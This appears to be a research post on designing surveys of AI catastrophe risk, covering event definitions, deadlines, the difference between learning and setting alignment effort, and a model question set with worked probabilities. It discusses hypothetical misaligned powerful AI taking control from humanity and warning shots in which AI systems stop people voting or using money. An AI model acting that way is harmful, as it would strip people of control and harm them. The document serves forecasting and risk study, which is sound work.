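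The question is still useful because, unlike a request for a percentage, it requires respondents to explain what would make the difference. One commenter described a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended in rapid agreement once the two people discussed specific rules for social media. The question is therefore a good follow-up if the survey names who carries out the policy and asks how much risk would remain.

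### Settling the event, the date and the effort

Most of these complaints are about questions that leave something out, and a survey's authors can put it in.

A survey should first define the event it asks about. According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, people use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two hundred years, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence. In an example from the comments, Alice's p(doom) is 90% and Bob's is 5%, although they expect much the same future. Alice is counting any permanent loss of human control. Bob thinks that is 95% likely but accepts it as a tradeoff for building AI, and his 5% covers only extinction.

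Forecasters can disagree enormously about one event and only mildly about another. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

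The date and the range of harms changed together, so the two pairs of numbers don't show which change mattered more. But the date clearly mattered, because the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. A survey with no deadline would have missed this difference.

The size of the loss needs a number too. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. That is easy to check, but it leaves out futures in which billions of people survive with no say in what happens. A threshold such as "at least half of the value the future could have had" includes those futures, but nobody can measure it. The second kind of threshold seems better for a survey of beliefs, because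 respondents only need to have the same event in mind.

A question about technical difficulty should state how much research people do, preferably in researcher-years, and who applies the results, which the 2021 survey left unclear. The survey could simply ask whether the best available methods would work if a careful team applied them fully. Careless use of a good method would then count as a failure of deployment and wouldn't make the technical problem look harder than it is.

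### Learning that effort is low, or making it low

Even a question with all of these details can go wrong at the word "if". Suppose it begins, "If alignment research stays at a low level." One respondent treats this as news and considers what sort of world would do so little research. Another imagines somebody cutting the research and leaving the rest of the world as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two in notation:

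Learning that effort is low: P(failure | low effort)

Making effort low: P(failure | do(low effort))

The two answers differ whenever something else affects both the amount of research and the chance of failure. In the earlier example, high effort went together with careful developers, so news of high effort was more reassuring than the research alone could justify. If people instead work harder because they see danger, news of high effort is less reassuring than the research alone would justify. Similarly, big fires attract more firefighters and do more damage, but sending fewer firefighters would not reduce the damage.

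Suppose a respondent doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard and gives each a 50% chance. If it is hard, early systems will misbehave in alarming ways, and society will probably respond with a lot of research.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that effort is high | 20% | 80% |
| Failure at low effort | 10% | 60% |
| Failure at high effort | 5% | 30% |

If this respondent learns that effort was low, the chance that alignment is easy rises from 50% to 80%, because people see little reason to do much when the problem is easy. The estimate of failure is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. If the respondent learns that effort was high, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 80%, and the estimate of failure is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%.

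Setting the effort from outside gives no evidence about whether the problem is easy or hard, so each stays at 50%. The probability of failure is then 35% at low effort and 17.5% at high effort.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, on learning the level of effort | 20% | 25% |
| Failure, if someone sets the level of effort | 35% | 17.5% |

Research halves the failure rate in both kinds of world, but this person becomes more worried on learning that there is more research. A funder who read the first row as the effect of research would wrongly conclude that research makes failure more likely. The second row describes technical difficulty, because the failure rate at a given level of effort should not depend on why people made the effort.

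The same ambiguity affects published forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They call the result a conditional tree. Each branch is an event, with a figure for how much more or less likely extinction becomes if the event happens. They didn't require the event to cause extinction, so the figures describe what forecasters would learn from the event.

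One event was a warning shot in which, by 2030, AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. The five experts who considered it thought, on average, that it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely. That would raise the expert group's average estimate from 17% to about 32%. This surprised Will Aldred, a reader of the results. He agreed that such an event would suggest that the world is more dangerous, but said it might also reduce the risk by frightening leaders into taking it seriously.

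The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was tiny and that this kind of warning shot might not provoke a useful reaction. In its project with concerned and skeptical forecasters, it had also asked about warning shots that kill many people or do great damage. The concerned group said such events would *lower* their estimates, the reverse of the other result, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. Even the figure of 1.9 does not justify every way of preventing warning shots, because a company that covered one up would deprive the world of the warning without reducing the danger.

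A condition can also combine two outcomes that have opposite effects on risk. In another branch of the tree, the condition was that by 2070 no AI system would both perform well on tests of general ability and show good signs of alignment. The experts thought this would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely, while the superforecasters thought 0.8 times as likely. The groups may have differed because the condition is true if people build AGI and fail to align it, but also if nobody builds AGI. Separate questions about these two outcomes would have shown whether the groups disagreed about alignment or had different futures in mind.

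Careful wording can distinguish the two readings of "if". "Suppose you learn in 2040 that effort was low" presents low effort only as evidence. To ask about the effect of an outside change in effort, the survey can give a cause unrelated to how dangerous AI looks, such as a bequest from someone with no opinion on the subject. Dafoe and colleagues had some success with chance events of this kind.

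### A model question set

These questions put the rules together, beginning with the definitions.

- *Powerful AI* means AI systems able to take control from humanity if nobody stops them.
- *A catastrophe* means that, by the end of 2100, misaligned AI has permanently destroyed at least half of the value that humanity's future could have had.
- *The methods fail* if the best alignment methods known when someone first builds powerful AI would not make it reliably do what its developers intend, even if a careful team applied them fully.
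- *Effort is high* if people do at least 100,000 researcher-years of alignment research between now and then. Otherwise it is low.

The questions all concern events up to the end of 2100. Questions 2 to 5 and Question 7 assume that someone builds powerful AI by then.

1. How likely is it that someone will build powerful AI?
2. How likely is it that effort will have been high?
3. Suppose you learn that effort was low. How likely is it that the methods fail? What if you learn that it was high?
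4. If the methods fail, how likely is it that a developer deploys misaligned powerful AI anyway? If the methods work, how likely is it that a developer does so by skipping them or applying them badly?
5. Suppose a developer has deployed misaligned powerful AI. How likely is it that people fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe?
6. How likely is a catastrophe overall?
7. Suppose a legal dispute unrelated to AI safety keeps effort low. How likely is it that the methods fail? Suppose instead that a bequest from someone with no opinion about AI makes effort high. How likely is it then? In both cases, powerful AI arrives on the date it otherwise would have, and companies and governments behave as they otherwise would have.
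8. Name one policy and who would carry it out. How likely is a catastrophe if they do?

Suppose the respondent who was unsure whether alignment is easy or hard gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds powerful AI | 80% |
| 2. Effort is high | 50% |
| 3. The methods fail, on learning that effort was low | 20% |
| 3. The methods fail, on learning that effort was high | 25% |
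| 4. Deployment of misaligned AI, if the methods fail | 60% |
| 4. Deployment of misaligned AI, if the methods work | 10% |
| 5. People fail to stop it | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe overall | 15% |
| 7. The methods fail, if the dispute keeps effort low | 35% |
| 7. The methods fail, if the bequest makes effort high | 17.5% |

The first five answers imply an overall figure, which may differ from the answer to Question 6:

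Methods fail = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 25% = 22.5%

Misaligned AI deployed = 0.225 × 60% + 0.775 × 10% = 21.25%

Catastrophe = 0.8 × 0.2125 × 40% = 6.8%

The answers to Question 7 shouldn't be used in this calculation, because a respondent who imagines setting the level of effort ignores what that level would indicate about the problem. Weighting those answers by the chance of each level of effort would give a failure rate of 26.25%.

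This person's answers to the separate questions imply a total of 6.8%, less than half of the 15% they reported. The survey should show them both numbers and let them change any answer. They might notice that their 15% included dictators using obedient AI, which the definition excludes, and lower it to 10%. They might also decide that a system able to take control from humanity would be harder to stop than they had assumed, and raise their answer to Question 5 from 40% to 60%. The separate answers would then imply 10.2%, close enough to their new total of 10%.

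People can also make two numbers agree by adjusting whichever is easier to change, so the organizers should publish the original answers as well.

McCaslin and colleagues used a similar check. The probability of an event multiplied by the probability of extinction given that event can't exceed the overall probability of extinction, so their survey prompted people to revise answers that broke this rule. In a later exercise, seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of four events, and the probability of extinction given each combination. The form showed them the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied.

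Readers can use the respondent's separate probabilities, but not the final estimate of about 10% alone, to work out what would reduce the risk. If alignment methods were certain to work, the risk would still be 4.8%, because developers might skip them or use them badly. Now suppose the respondent answers Question 8 with a government inspection system, and expects it to cut the chance of deployment from 60% to 20% if the methods fail and from 10% to 2% if they work. The risk would then fall to 2.9% even without extra progress on alignment, which gives this respondent a good reason to support inspections ahead of research.

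Question 7 shows what research could achieve. If deployment and containment stay the same, the risk of a catastrophe is 13.2% when the dispute keeps research effort low and 9% when the bequest makes it high. The additional research halves the chance that the methods fail but reduces the risk by only about a third.

### Where would the disagreements show?

The forecasters in the 2023 project might have disagreed little on Question 1. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, though that is a lower bar than being able to take control from humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to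 extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the second is mainly about alignment, and the last two would affect the answer to Question 5.

Separate questions may reveal a disagreement without resolving it. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best would close only about 5% of it, on average.

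Averages can also hide large differences between answers to conditional questions. On average, the superforecasters said the warning shot about voting, movement and money would make extinction 13 times as likely, but this figure came almost entirely from one person. The others changed their estimates little or not at all. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of the extinction risk they saw (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) lay in a scenario they considered very unlikely. Publishing individual answers, as Bensinger did, would let readers notice such cases.

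Detailed questions also take time. McCaslin and colleagues told the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions. The experts had less time, so each chose to answer either three or six. Only superforecasters did the exercise with 16 combinations, because it was laborious. A survey of more than a hundred busy researchers would have to be much shorter, and the model set already asks for 11 probabilities. If the set had to be shortened, the last two questions could be asked of only a random half of the respondents, since the check doesn't use them.

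Estimating the parts of a risk separately may change a respondent's estimate of the total. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25% in the main survey and 0.94% in the later exercise, because two people had raised theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. At least seven months had passed, so they may have been reacting to events, but the exercise could also have changed their minds. Organizers could test this by asking a random half of the respondents for the overall figure first and the other half for the parts first.

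The model set also imposes one way of dividing up the problem, which some people will find unnatural. Someone who expects humanity to hand over power gradually, through thousands of sensible decisions, may not recognize any moment at which a developer "deploys" the dangerous system. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities, on the principle that correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one. A survey could use its own breakdown this way and let respondents describe any route to catastrophe it misses, with a probability for each. Otherwise, respondents would have to leave other routes out of the total or force them into steps where they don't fit.
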